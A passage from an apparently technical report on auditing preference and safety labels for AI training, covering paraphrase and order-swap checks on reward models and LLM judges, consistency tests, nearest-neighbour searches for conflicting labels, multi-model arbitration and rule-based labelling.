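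1[RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l)] = 1[RM(x̃, ỹ_w) > RM(x̃, ỹ_l)]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response, y_l the rejected response and RM the score. A tilde marks an edited version, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and all of them became less accurate after edits that should have left the label alone. In RewardBench's mathematics examples, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one had it under a heading. Swapping the two layouts could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some of the models had evidently learned to favour boxed answers, and as labellers they would tend to do so even when the answer was wrong.

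Some of the 28 edits are unfair tests of a labeller. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the incorrect code, which might distract a person too. Another deletes a random word, which could reverse the meaning if the word is "not". The results for paraphrases alone are the most relevant to a label audit.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Ordinary training minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the human score s. They added a second term for each response y and its paraphrase ỹ:

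(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

The number α, which they set to 10, determines how heavily the model pays for scoring the two versions differently. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training: accuracy, original → edited | Consistency training: accuracy, original → edited | Points lost to paraphrasing alone, ordinary → consistency |
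|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

Consistency training reduced the overall loss in every category, including for edits that were nothing like the paraphrases used in training. But it also lowered accuracy on the original examples by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and it did not make the model more robust to paraphrases of reasoning problems. On safety, the ordinary model was still more accurate after the edits, perhaps because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. Responses selected by the consistency-trained reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those selected by the ordinary one. The judge was another language model, so this is only modest evidence that people would prefer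 them.

The added term does not contain the human score, so a model can satisfy it perfectly by giving a response and its paraphrase the same wrong score. If a reward model was trained this way, passing a paraphrase check is therefore weaker evidence that its labels are correct.

The losses in the table also understate the number of conflicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If paraphrasing makes nine correct choices in 100 wrong and four wrong choices right, accuracy falls by only five points although 13 choices have changed. The 11.8-point loss on safety therefore means that at least 11.8% of the choices changed. Chataigner and colleagues, who met the same problem when testing how models answer questions, point out that a test may find no significant change in accuracy even though a model has changed many answers. An audit should therefore count the labels that change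 instead of relying on the change in accuracy.

### Rewording the instructions

For the instruction check, Yagubyan wrote a second judging prompt that meant the same as the first and ran both prompts 20 times on ten questions with two judges. The most common verdict changed in 25% of the 20 question-judge pairs. Chance probably doesn't explain all of this, because in the main experiment the majority of 11 trials matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. But the 25% figure is a rough estimate, since it comes from only about five changed verdicts.

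An audit also has to separate a rewording from a change in what the instructions ask. Outside alignment data, *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to label 18,797 job tasks by how far current technology could take them over. The instructions for the 124 countries differed only in the country's name, but the name was supposed to affect the labels, because a task may be worth automating only where firms have the machinery and digital records. When the model considered local conditions instead of American ones, 43.2% of the labels in low-income countries changed from automatable to not automatable, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Instructions for safety labels contain similar details, such as the users' age or the country whose law applies, and a fair rewording has to preserve them.

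Garg and colleagues also warn that labels can agree across prompts because they share the same errors. Conversely, when two versions of the instructions produce different labels, the labeller may have followed each version faithfully, and the auditor may have found an ambiguity in the rule.

### Swapping the order of two responses

Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges at temperature 0, which makes their answers as repeatable as possible. They showed every pair of responses in both orders and defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour the first response. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bias was 0.125, both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeating their own verdicts. A judge can be both repeatable and biased,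 because one that always picks the first response gives the same verdict every time, whatever the responses say.

A judge's position bias implies a minimum conflict rate. Let f be the share of pairs in which the judge picks whichever response comes first in both orders, and s the share in which it picks whichever comes second. In all other pairs, it picks the same response both times, so each position wins once. Ignoring ties, the position bias is |f − s|/2 and the conflict rate is f + s, which is at least twice the bias. The conflict rate is therefore at least 38% for Qwen 3 8B and at least 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

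The bias does not set a matching maximum on the number of conflicts. A judge that always picked the first response shown in half the pairs and the second in the other half would have a bias of zero but a conflict on every pair. For this reason, *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes a judge's overall lean toward one position from its sensitivity to order, and reports biases of 0.04 or less in judges whose verdicts sometimes reversed.

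Some recent LLM judges are highly sensitive to the order of responses. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs from one data set, and GPT-5.2 did so for 55.6% from another. Choosing at random would produce 50%. Yet GPT-4o-mini's position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.047. The difference may come from the material, since long responses are probably harder to compare, but a good result on one data set doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

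Even the position a model favours can change between studies. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response, which won a majority on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different data set, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's order-dependent verdicts went to the second response. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 794 of 908 such verdicts went to the second response and only one to the first. Auditors therefore cannot correct for position with a fixed adjustment taken from another study.

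A judge that fails the order swap may still have noticed the important difference between the responses. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the sound design in one order but not in the other. In those cases, another model checked the explanations Claude Opus 4.6 gave for its correct choices and found that 92% identified the planted flaw. Lucky guesses would rarely come with the right explanation. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.004.

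A common rule for handling these conflicts is to record a tie whenever the verdict reverses. *Judging the Judges* found that this rule raised one Gemini model's agreement with people by 4.7 points on MT-Bench. On a set of deliberately misleading examples, however, it lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, because it replaced correct verdicts with ties on pairs that had a clear winner. A reversal is good evidence that the labeller is unreliable on a pair, but not that the responses are equally good.

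Auditors should also check where the chosen response appears in each pair. RewardBench originally listed it first every time, so a judge that tended to pick the first response would have looked accurate. Norman and colleagues randomised the order before using RewardBench.

### Comparing direct and indirect judgements

Preference judgements can also conflict across several questions. A labeller who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested a stricter version of this rule with dollar amounts. They gave six language models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked the models each of 300 questions 15 times and compared the average answers.

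One kind of question asked how much the price of offer b would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and offer a. If each offer has a single value U to that person, the answer should be U(b) − U(a). A route through a third offer, c, should produce the same total:

[U(c) − U(a)] + [U(b) − U(c)] = U(b) − U(a)

Suppose a model estimates directly that flight B could cost $30 more before the person would be indifferent between it and flight A, which favours B at the current prices. When the comparison goes through flight C, the model's estimates are $50 and then −$60, which add up to −$10 and favour A instead.

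The second test used separate questions about the most the person would pay for each item. If the person would pay up to $500 for a flight listed at $400 and up to $350 for one listed at $300, the first is the better deal by $50, and the direct comparison should favor it.

| Result for each model | Direct comparison against two steps | Comparison against separate valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 96 | 48 |
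| Share with a statistically clear gap | 6.2–68.8% | 41.7–87.5% |
| Share with a reversed preference | 0–4.2% | 2.1–12.5% |

About 5% of perfectly consistent comparisons would show a clear gap by chance, so the lowest figure, from Qwen 3.6 27B, is close to what noise alone would produce. Most of the others are far above it. Reversals were much rarer because Ford and colleagues counted one only when both estimates differed clearly from zero in opposite directions. Repeating each question supplied the baseline, and the remaining reversals are unlikely to be mostly noise. Asking about items separately caused more inconsistency than adding a step.

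The scenarios were artificial, and none of the judgements were about a chat model's responses. Still, alignment data also mix comparisons with separate ratings. If a labeller rates one response 4 out of 5 and another 3, but marks the second as chosen, the ratings conflict with the choice, provided both are meant to measure the same quality.

Such conflicts are most likely between responses that are nearly equal. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's circular preferences occur mostly among options of similar value. Yagubyan's judges chose winners even though their average ratings for the two responses differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10, depending on the judge. Auditors should therefore count conflicts between near-equals separately, because the rule may not clearly determine which response is better.

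## Conflicting labels on similar examples already in the data

Contrast sets and paraphrase checks need new text, which takes time to write and may not read like the rest of the data. But large data sets already contain many near-copies, because thousands of people ask chat models for the same things. If two near-copies have different labels, the auditor has a minimal pair without writing one. The labellers also assigned both labels during ordinary work, so they cannot have behaved differently because they suspected a test.

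The drawback is that nobody planned the difference between the two examples or recorded in advance how their labels should relate, so the auditor has to work out what differs and then whether it matters under the rule.

### Repeated phrases in tagged text

Dickinson and Meurers (2003), in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, looked for errors in *Wall Street Journal* text in which every word is tagged with its part of speech, such as noun or preposition. A program had assigned the tags and people had corrected them. The same word can correctly have different tags. "Can" is a noun in "a can of beer" and an auxiliary verb in "I can play the piano". A difference in tags may therefore be an error or a real ambiguity, and Dickinson and Meurers used the surrounding words to tell which.

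A variation n-gram is a string of n words that occurs more than once and contains a word tagged differently in different places. The word whose tag varies is called the nucleus. For example, the phrase "to ward off a hostile takeover attempt by two European shipping concerns" appears more than once, and "off" is tagged as a preposition in one place and a particle in another. The search starts with single words that have more than one tag. It adds a neighbouring word on either side, keeps the longer strings that still repeat with different tags, and repeats these steps until no such strings are left.

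Two rules of thumb separate errors from ambiguities:

1. **Trust long matches.** The more identical words there are around the nucleus, the less likely it is that the context justifies different tags.
2. **Distrust the edges.** If the nucleus is the first or last word of the match, the word that decides its tag may lie just outside. "Joined" began one 37-word match, but "has" came before it in only one of the two places, so both tags were right.

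The search found 2,495 nuclei in matches of at least six words. Dickinson and Meurers checked them all by hand and found that 2,436, or 98%, were errors. Of the 59 real ambiguities, 57 were at the edge of a match. The longest match was 224 words long and contained ten nuclei, all of them errors. They made 4,417 corrections to fix the errors they could resolve.

The tagging guide did not settle which tag was right for 140 of the errors, so these could not be resolved. In "Salomon Brothers", "Brothers" was tagged as a singular name 42 times and as a plural name 30 times. Either tag might have been acceptable, but the context gave no reason to use both.

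Dickinson and Meurers expected the method to work best on text corrected by hand, because a person who checks a program's output will fix a mistake in some places and miss it in others. Safety labels that a model assigns and people then correct could become inconsistent in the same way.

The high precision depends on exact repetition, which is rare in most data. In *Annotation Error Detection*, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) compared 18 ways of finding label errors on nine English data sets. On news articles with labels for the names of people, places and organisations, variation n-grams found only 3% of the plain errors and 11% of the inconsistencies in the easiest group, because few contexts matched word for word. Requests to a chat model probably repeat even less, apart from greetings and other stock phrases.

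### Searching by meaning

Newer methods match prompts with similar meanings instead of identical words. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each example, the auditor retrieves the k most similar prompts, its nearest neighbours, and compares their labels with the example's label.

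There are several ways to turn the comparison into a score. One method, described in *LEMoN* (2024), takes a vote among the neighbours' labels. Klie and colleagues tested another, which weights the neighbours by closeness and calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each label's share of the total weight. The entropy is zero if all the neighbours have the same label and highest if the weight is evenly divided among the labels.

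The entropy method did badly overall. On three data sets of whole sentences or documents, its average precision, which measures how well it ranked wrong labels above right ones, was between 0.05 and 0.13 out of 1. Klie and colleagues blame the quality of the embeddings and the difficulty of measuring distance between vectors with many dimensions. Another likely reason is that the score ignores the example's own label, so a mislabelled example scores zero when its neighbours all share one label.

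The entropy method did better on inconsistencies that were harder to find. In the news articles, labellers had sometimes marked the name of a national sports team as a place and sometimes as an organisation. Training a model on the labels and flagging those that differed from its predictions found 31% of the moderately difficult inconsistencies, while the entropy method found 44%. A model trained on the data will learn to repeat a common mistake, but comparing similar examples can still reveal it if other labellers labelled them differently.

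### Similar wording, different correct labels

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to find conflicts in two collections of human ratings. They compared only ratings by the same person, so disagreement between labellers could not cause the conflicts. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100, they found seven pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These pairs gave 673 comparisons, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of them.

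However, they read the seven pairs and judged only three to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt deserved a higher rating than the other, so a 20-point gap could be right and a tie wrong. The count of 240 combines both kinds of pair. It also doesn't match their later breakdown, in which about 255 comparisons from the four unequal pairs alone had gaps of 16 to 30 points. The three equivalent pairs are easier to interpret. Their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons, and one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls but 0 to a differently worded version.

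The other collection, PRISM, contained some exact copies of prompts and responses, which can be used to check a person's consistency without collecting new ratings. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person's ratings of an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points.

A stricter similarity threshold would not solve the problem. "How do I reset the password on my email account?" and the same question about a flatmate's account would be close neighbours under almost any embedding, but the correct labels are "comply" for the first and "refuse" for the second. A search for differing labels will flag the pair when it is labelled correctly, and will miss the error if a careless labeller has marked both "refuse". An auditor can avoid both mistakes by comparing recorded facts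 of the kind Lyu and Rahmani used, which here would include who owns the account.

### Why preference pairs are harder

A safety label describes one prompt or response, so the labels on two near-copies can be compared directly. Preference labels are harder to compare, because two pairs with the same prompt usually contain four different responses. Suppose two records ask for an explanation of rainbows for a six-year-old. In one, the labeller chose a simple explanation over a derivation of the angle of refraction. In the other, the labeller chose a slightly technical explanation over a simple one that said rainbows are painted on clouds. Both choices are right, even though only the first favours the simpler response.

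Two preference pairs can conflict only if their responses differ in the same relevant way. For example, both pairs might offer a choice between giving the steps and refusing. Someone has to work out what each choice was about before comparing the pairs.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) use a language model for this task. They show the model one labelled record as an example and measure how much it changes the model's prediction of the label on a similar record. The example should raise the probability the model gives to the second record's existing label if the two labels follow the same principle, and lower it if they follow opposite principles.

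### How the score works

The procedure for preference data has five steps:

1. Embed every prompt and retrieve its 15 nearest neighbours.
2. Show a language model record i, with both responses in random order, and note the probability it gives to the recorded choice.
3. Put a neighbour j and its recorded choice in front of record i and note the new probability. Repeat this for every neighbour.
4. Average the changes, and compare the average with those of the neighbours.
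5. Pair each record that has an extreme score with the neighbour that lowered the probability most, and ask an arbitrator whether either label is wrong.

The change in the third step is a difference between two log-likelihoods, which are logarithms of probabilities:

ΔLLᵢⱼ = log P(yᵢ | xⱼ, yⱼ, xᵢ) − log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here x is a prompt with its two responses and y is the recorded choice. The average of ΔLLᵢⱼ over all of i's neighbours is eᵢ. Some topics produce larger changes than others, so the final score measures how unusual eᵢ is in its own neighbourhood:

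Advₑ(i) = (eᵢ − μ) / σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are taken over the e values of record i and its neighbours.

Suppose a record asks how to get into a flatmate's email account, and the labeller has wrongly chosen the steps over a refusal. With three neighbours and invented probabilities, the calculation might go as follows:

| Example shown first | Choice in that example | Probability of the recorded choice (steps) | ΔLL |
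|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 | – |
| Getting into a colleague's chat account | refusal | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Getting into a partner's email account | refusal | 0.10 | −1.39 |
| Resetting the password on one's own account | steps | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The average change is −0.69, so an example typically halves the probability of the recorded choice. If the three neighbours have averages of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.00 when the model predicts their own labels, the mean of all four values is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The flatmate record then scores (−0.69 + 0.10) / 0.35, or about −1.7. This is an extreme result, because no record in a group of four can score below −1.73. The request about the partner's account lowered the probability most, so the arbitrator sees it alongside the flatmate record.

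A correct label can get the same score. If most neighbours of a request about the user's own account were about breaking into other people's accounts, the refusals given to those neighbours could make the label "steps" look just as unlikely. The score does not depend on the labelling rule, so the arbitrator has to tell a wrong label from a correct exception.

Song and colleagues also flag records with very high scores. For these records, the model usually gives the recorded choice such a low initial probability that almost any example raises it. A high score therefore mainly indicates that the model's prediction differs from the label, whatever the neighbours' labels are. A low score is better evidence of a conflict between records. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the average log-likelihood of low-scoring records fell from about −1.8 to −3.27 when the model was given their neighbours as examples.

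The method takes its name from the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages what one player adds to every possible group of the others. With 15 neighbours there are 32,768 groups, so Song and colleagues measure only what each neighbour adds by itself. For 200 records, they compared this shortcut with an estimate based on larger groups. The shortcut's rankings and the estimate's had an average correlation of 0.66, close to the 0.73 between two halves of the estimate. The shortcut therefore seems to lose little, though this does not show that either ranking finds wrong labels.

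### What the audits found

Song and colleagues audited two data sets. HelpSteer2 contains responses that people graded from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. HH-RLHF contains preference pairs from conversations about being helpful and harmless, with 160,800 for training and 8,552 for testing. The arbitrator was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Data | What the arbitrator confirmed | Flagged | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
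| HelpSteer2 | contradictory ratings | 18 of 70 pairs (25.7%) | 4 of 70 pairs (5.7%) |
| HH-RLHF, training | the flagged or random record is at fault | 32.4% of 8,485 | 14.9% of 1,490 |
| HH-RLHF, test | the flagged or random record is at fault | 31.5% of 448 | 18.4% |

The HelpSteer2 audit used a different score because the grades already provide a contrast. Among the 8,433 responses with the top grade, Song and colleagues flagged 344 that made the model worse at predicting other top-graded responses. They then searched near each one for a similar response with a grade of 0 or 1, and found the 70 pairs. In one pair, both users wanted research on apps for reporting road problems. One response listed papers that Song and colleagues could not verify and got a 4, while the other cited equally unverifiable statistics and got a 1. The prompts and responses are both similar, so this is close to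 a true minimal pair. The numbers are small, so the real advantage over the control could plausibly be anywhere from less than twofold to more than twelvefold.

Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 records in the HH-RLHF training data with the most extreme scores, about 5% of the total. The arbitrator found a contradiction in 41% of the pairs it judged, and attributed 78% of those contradictions to the flagged record, alone or with its neighbour. This suggests that the score often identifies the record at fault. When Song and colleagues chose the first record at random and the arbitrator attributed the contradiction to only one of the two, it picked the first record in 54% of cases, so the order of the records had little effect on its verdicts.

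The 14.9% for random records is not an estimate of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF, because Song and colleagues also had the arbitrator judge each random record together with its most contradicting neighbour. Seeing an opposing choice may have made the arbitrator flag more labels, while its instructions to ignore close calls and flag only "objectively" wrong labels would have made it flag fewer. Two other random samples gave rates of 15.8% and 19.7%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in the same data set at 38.97%. With the 19.7% sample as the control, labels on records with extreme scores were judged wrong 1.6 to 1.9 times as often as labels on random records, instead of 2.2 times.

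The arbitrator also had instructions to put harmlessness above helpfulness. If the original labellers weighed the two differently, some of the confirmed faults reflect a change of rule rather than a mistake in applying the old one.

Two neighbours can be only loosely related. In one record from the test data, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive, and the labeller preferred a response that suggests trying to drive first as a test over one that recommends a bus or a taxi. Its most contradicting neighbour is a request for help with cheating the way out of a drink-driving charge, where the labeller preferred a refusal. The arbitrator rightly blamed the first label, but the evidence against it came from reading that record alone, because a rule could consistently favour both choices. For pairs like this, the neighbour search helps choose which records to review, but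 the logic of a contrast set does not apply.

Song and colleagues report that a simpler method than the neighbour score, ranking records by the model's initial uncertainty about the label, missed more than 99% of the faulty records with low scores. But by definition, the labels on those records look ordinary until the model is given their neighbours. The loss partway through ordinary preference training, which measures how badly the model fits each record, did better than the neighbour score. Given one faulty record and one sound one, the loss ranked the faulty one higher 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the neighbour score and 50% for guessing. Both methods need about ten hours of computing on a single high-end processor, but the neighbour score is available before training starts.

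### Three arbitrators on the same pairs

The training audit used one AI arbitrator and no new human labels. For the test data, Song and colleagues also had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judge the 448 pairs. Gemini flagged a contradiction in 38.4% of them, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Any two models agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%.

This is weak agreement. Two arbitrators that flagged pairs at random at those rates would agree on 53% to 57% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is at most about 0.3. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different standards for calling a label wrong, but this can explain only part of the disagreement. If Claude had only been stricter than Gemini, it would have flagged a subset of the pairs Gemini flagged, and the two would have agreed on 87%.

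Gemini flagged 191 labels in the test data as wrong. At least two arbitrators rejected 118 labels, and all three rejected only 38. An auditor who needs a reliable list should therefore use the labels that all three reject, though this list will miss many real errors.

Song and colleagues also asked three other models which response was better. The models' choices differed from the human label on about 37% of the full test set but on 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini confirmed. The full test set is a poor baseline because the flagging process favours labels that a language model would not predict. A fairer baseline is the flagged records that Gemini cleared, where the models' choices differed from the label 53% to 61% of the time. This comparison still supports Gemini's verdicts, but language models may share the same biases, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

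### What happened in training

To see how confirmed errors affect training, Song and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on the original HH-RLHF data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After 100 steps, the model fitted confirmed errors about as well as other records. After 1,200 steps, it favoured the chosen response in 71% of a clean sample but only 41% of the confirmed errors, even though it had trained on both. For flagged records that the arbitrator had cleared, the figure was about 64%.

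They also compared the direction in which each record would push the model's parameters with the direction in which the parameters moved over the next 500 steps. The parameters moved against 56.7% of the confirmed errors, 44.9% of the cleared records and 37.0% of the clean sample. The confirmed errors therefore already conflicted with the rest of the data more often than the other records did, before the model fitted them any worse.

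This is good evidence that the labels conflict with the rest of the data, but weaker evidence that they are wrong. A model would also struggle to learn a correct exception that most labellers had overlooked. For example, if the rule allowed helping with another person's account at the owner's request, but 90% of the labellers refused anyway, training would go against the labels from the few who followed the rule.

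Finally, Song and colleagues trained the model from scratch on four versions of the data. The table gives the share of test pairs in which it favoured the response marked as chosen:

| Training data | Original test labels | Repaired test labels | 142 test labels that the arbitrator reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
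| All flagged records deleted, without arbitration | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |
| Reversed labels flipped, pairs with two wrong labels deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |

Flipping the reversed labels improved the result on the full test set the most, by about half a point. A second run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, gained only 0.1 points on the original test labels, so the half-point gain may be partly due to chance. The largest gain on the reversed test labels, 3.52 points, is a difference of five pairs.

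A better-controlled test took one checkpoint from near the end of training and completed the training ten times, five on the repaired data and five on the unchanged data. All five runs on the repaired data scored higher on the reversed labels than any run on the unchanged data, by an average of 3.6 points. On the full test set with repaired labels, the average gain was only 0.15 points, though the repaired data had less time to have an effect. The improvement on the reversed labels is probably real, but the effect on overall accuracy is small and uncertain.

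Deleting every flagged record worked almost as well as using an arbitrator, but it discarded 4,969 records that the arbitrator had cleared. It could also remove rare requests, whose nearest neighbours may not be very similar to them. One example might be a request for access to a dead parent's email account. Its nearest neighbours would probably be requests to break into living people's accounts, so a correct "comply" label could look like a conflict. Song and colleagues therefore spared any record that appeared among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other record. This protected 2,409 records, including 39 that the arbitrator had found faulty.

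## Deciding which label is wrong and estimating the error rate

Auditors need to know why two labels conflict before they delete or flip either one. In the password audit, the labeller marked "refuse" for a request to reset a flatmate's password, and did so again when the user added "She asked me to." The rule allows help at the owner's request, so the second label should have been "comply". Five explanations are possible, and each has its own test:

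| Explanation | How it could produce this conflict | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit | The rule requires proof of permission, so the added words change nothing | Check the edit against the rule again | The expected labels were wrong |
| Slip | The labeller missed the last four words | Have the same person relabel both requests blind | The conflict disappears |
| Systematic bias | The labeller refuses anything about other people's accounts | Compare labellers across many pairs | One labeller's conflicts keep going the same way |
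| Unclear or contradictory rule | One clause forbids access, another allows it with permission, and neither takes priority | Ask which clause applies | Labellers name different clauses, or none |
| Reasonable disagreement | Labellers apply the same clause, but some doubt the user's word | Collect several judgements, with reasons | Labels stay split, and the reasons on both sides fit the rule |

Auditors should have the edit checked before relabelling, because relabelling a pair with a bad edit only reproduces a false conflict. The checker should not see the recorded labels. The checker should also review a random sample of all pairs, including those without a conflict, because the error-rate calculation below depends on the share of bad edits among all pairs.

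### Slips and biases

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is a good model for a blind relabel. People rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. A few pairs contained two identical responses, to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. Each person's ratings were very stable, but people agreed with one another much less about meaning than about form. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. Labels can therefore still conflict after relabelling even when no annotator made a slip.

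Relabelling takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that people doing it may become careless or lower their standards as they tire. Auditors can limit the work by repeating only the conflicting pairs, plus some others so that labellers don't learn that every repeated item is suspect.

If the original labeller is no longer available, someone else can relabel the pair. Suppose only two labels are possible and the new labeller is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the original labeller. One new label on either request will then identify the faulty original 90% of the time. If the new labeller relabels both requests and the new labels satisfy the expected relation, they will identify it about 99% of the time.

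In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) also collected annotators' reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs for whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. In one pair, the first sentence said that the Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert local people, and the second said that they had helped to convert them. One annotator labelled this both a contradiction and an implication, and explained the implication by writing that "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence had a speaker, and all four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation,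 later rejected it.

The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (88.6%) and rejected every explanation for 129 of the 878 distinct labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 items. That count probably includes every item with a rejected explanation, because 129 labels could account for at most 129 items. Both error counts are likely to be higher than in ordinary data, because earlier annotators had disagreed about every one of these sentence pairs.

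People are worse at finding their own errors when these come from a lasting misunderstanding. Of the 153 explanations for "neither" that anyone rejected, 92 were rejected by the other annotators but still accepted by the people who wrote them. An auditor who only asks labellers to review their own work will miss many of these errors.

Comparing labellers can reveal that one of them interprets a label differently. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell sharply when a new annotator joined two experienced ones. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Slips would have gone in both directions. A gap this wide therefore suggests that the newcomer had a different idea of what counts as stigma, though it does not show whose idea matched the instructions.

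A few labels per person are not enough for this comparison. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to tell which of Weber-Genzel's four annotators had written a label and its explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The program could also use writing style, so a habit that shows only in the labels would probably take even more examples to detect.

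An auditor should compare labellers clause by clause, not just by an overall rate for each person. *Who and What?* (2026) found that much of the variation in labels came from how particular people reacted to particular items, rather than from the people's characteristics or the items alone. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), some pairs of annotators consistently sided with each other. If the original labeller and the checker are such a pair, their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

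### Testing the rule itself

When labellers name different clauses for the same request, the fault may lie in the rule. Lyu and Rahmani, whose recorded facts can help auditors catch bad paraphrases, wrote their rules so that a computer could check them for contradictions and gaps. Their method is called Symbolic Preference Labeling, and these are its eight rules:

| Request | Response | Verdict |
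|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | gives information | helpful compliance |
| Harmless topic | refuses | unjustified refusal |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, no method or steps requested | gives information | helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, no method or steps requested | refuses | unjustified refusal |
| Sensitive topic, method or steps requested | gives information | harmful compliance |
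| Sensitive topic, method or steps requested | refuses | justified refusal |
| Self-harm, unless framed as above with no method or steps requested | refuses but offers sources of help | justified refusal |
| Any topic | neither refuses nor gives information | partial compliance |

The verdicts have a fixed order, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

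Two rules contradict each other if they can apply to the same case but give different verdicts. The eight rules make 28 pairs. In three of these, both rules give the same verdict, so they can't contradict each other. For each of the other 25, Lyu and Rahmani used a solver to search for a combination of facts to which both rules would apply. It found none, which proves that no two of the rules contradict each other for any possible combination of facts, including those that don't occur in the data.

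Searching for gaps is simpler. The language model assigns one of ten topics and records nine yes-or-no facts about the request and the response. That makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations, of which 476 match no rule. Of these, 384 concern topics outside the main categories, such as gambling, 84 are spread evenly over seven sensitive topics, and eight concern self-harm. For example, "Why do burglars prefer skeleton keys?" matches no rule if the user doesn't mention a novel, a class or a historical period. The topic is sensitive but the user hasn't asked for a method, so the rules don't determine whether a refusal is justified. Human labellers would have to decide, and many of their conflicting labels would result from the gap in the rules.

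The 476 combinations are 9.3% of the total, but only seven of the 836 responses in Lyu and Rahmani's selected pairs matched no rule. That rate is too low an estimate for new data, because they started from pairs that an earlier run of the rules had already labeled.

The labels can still be wrong, because the rules can be applied perfectly to facts that the language model got wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's facts about 200 requests with the most common answers of six people. They could compare 182 of these on whether the request asked for step-by-step instructions. The model wrongly recorded that it did in 43 cases and never missed a real request for them. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can make the rules count an unjustified refusal as justified. Lyu and Rahmani did not check the facts about the responses or the finished preference labels.

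The rules may also be wrong. If a user asks for a method on a sensitive topic and gets a safe alternative, the response counts as "harmful compliance" under these rules, because the recorded facts don't distinguish safe information from dangerous information. A solver cannot detect this fault because it creates no contradiction.

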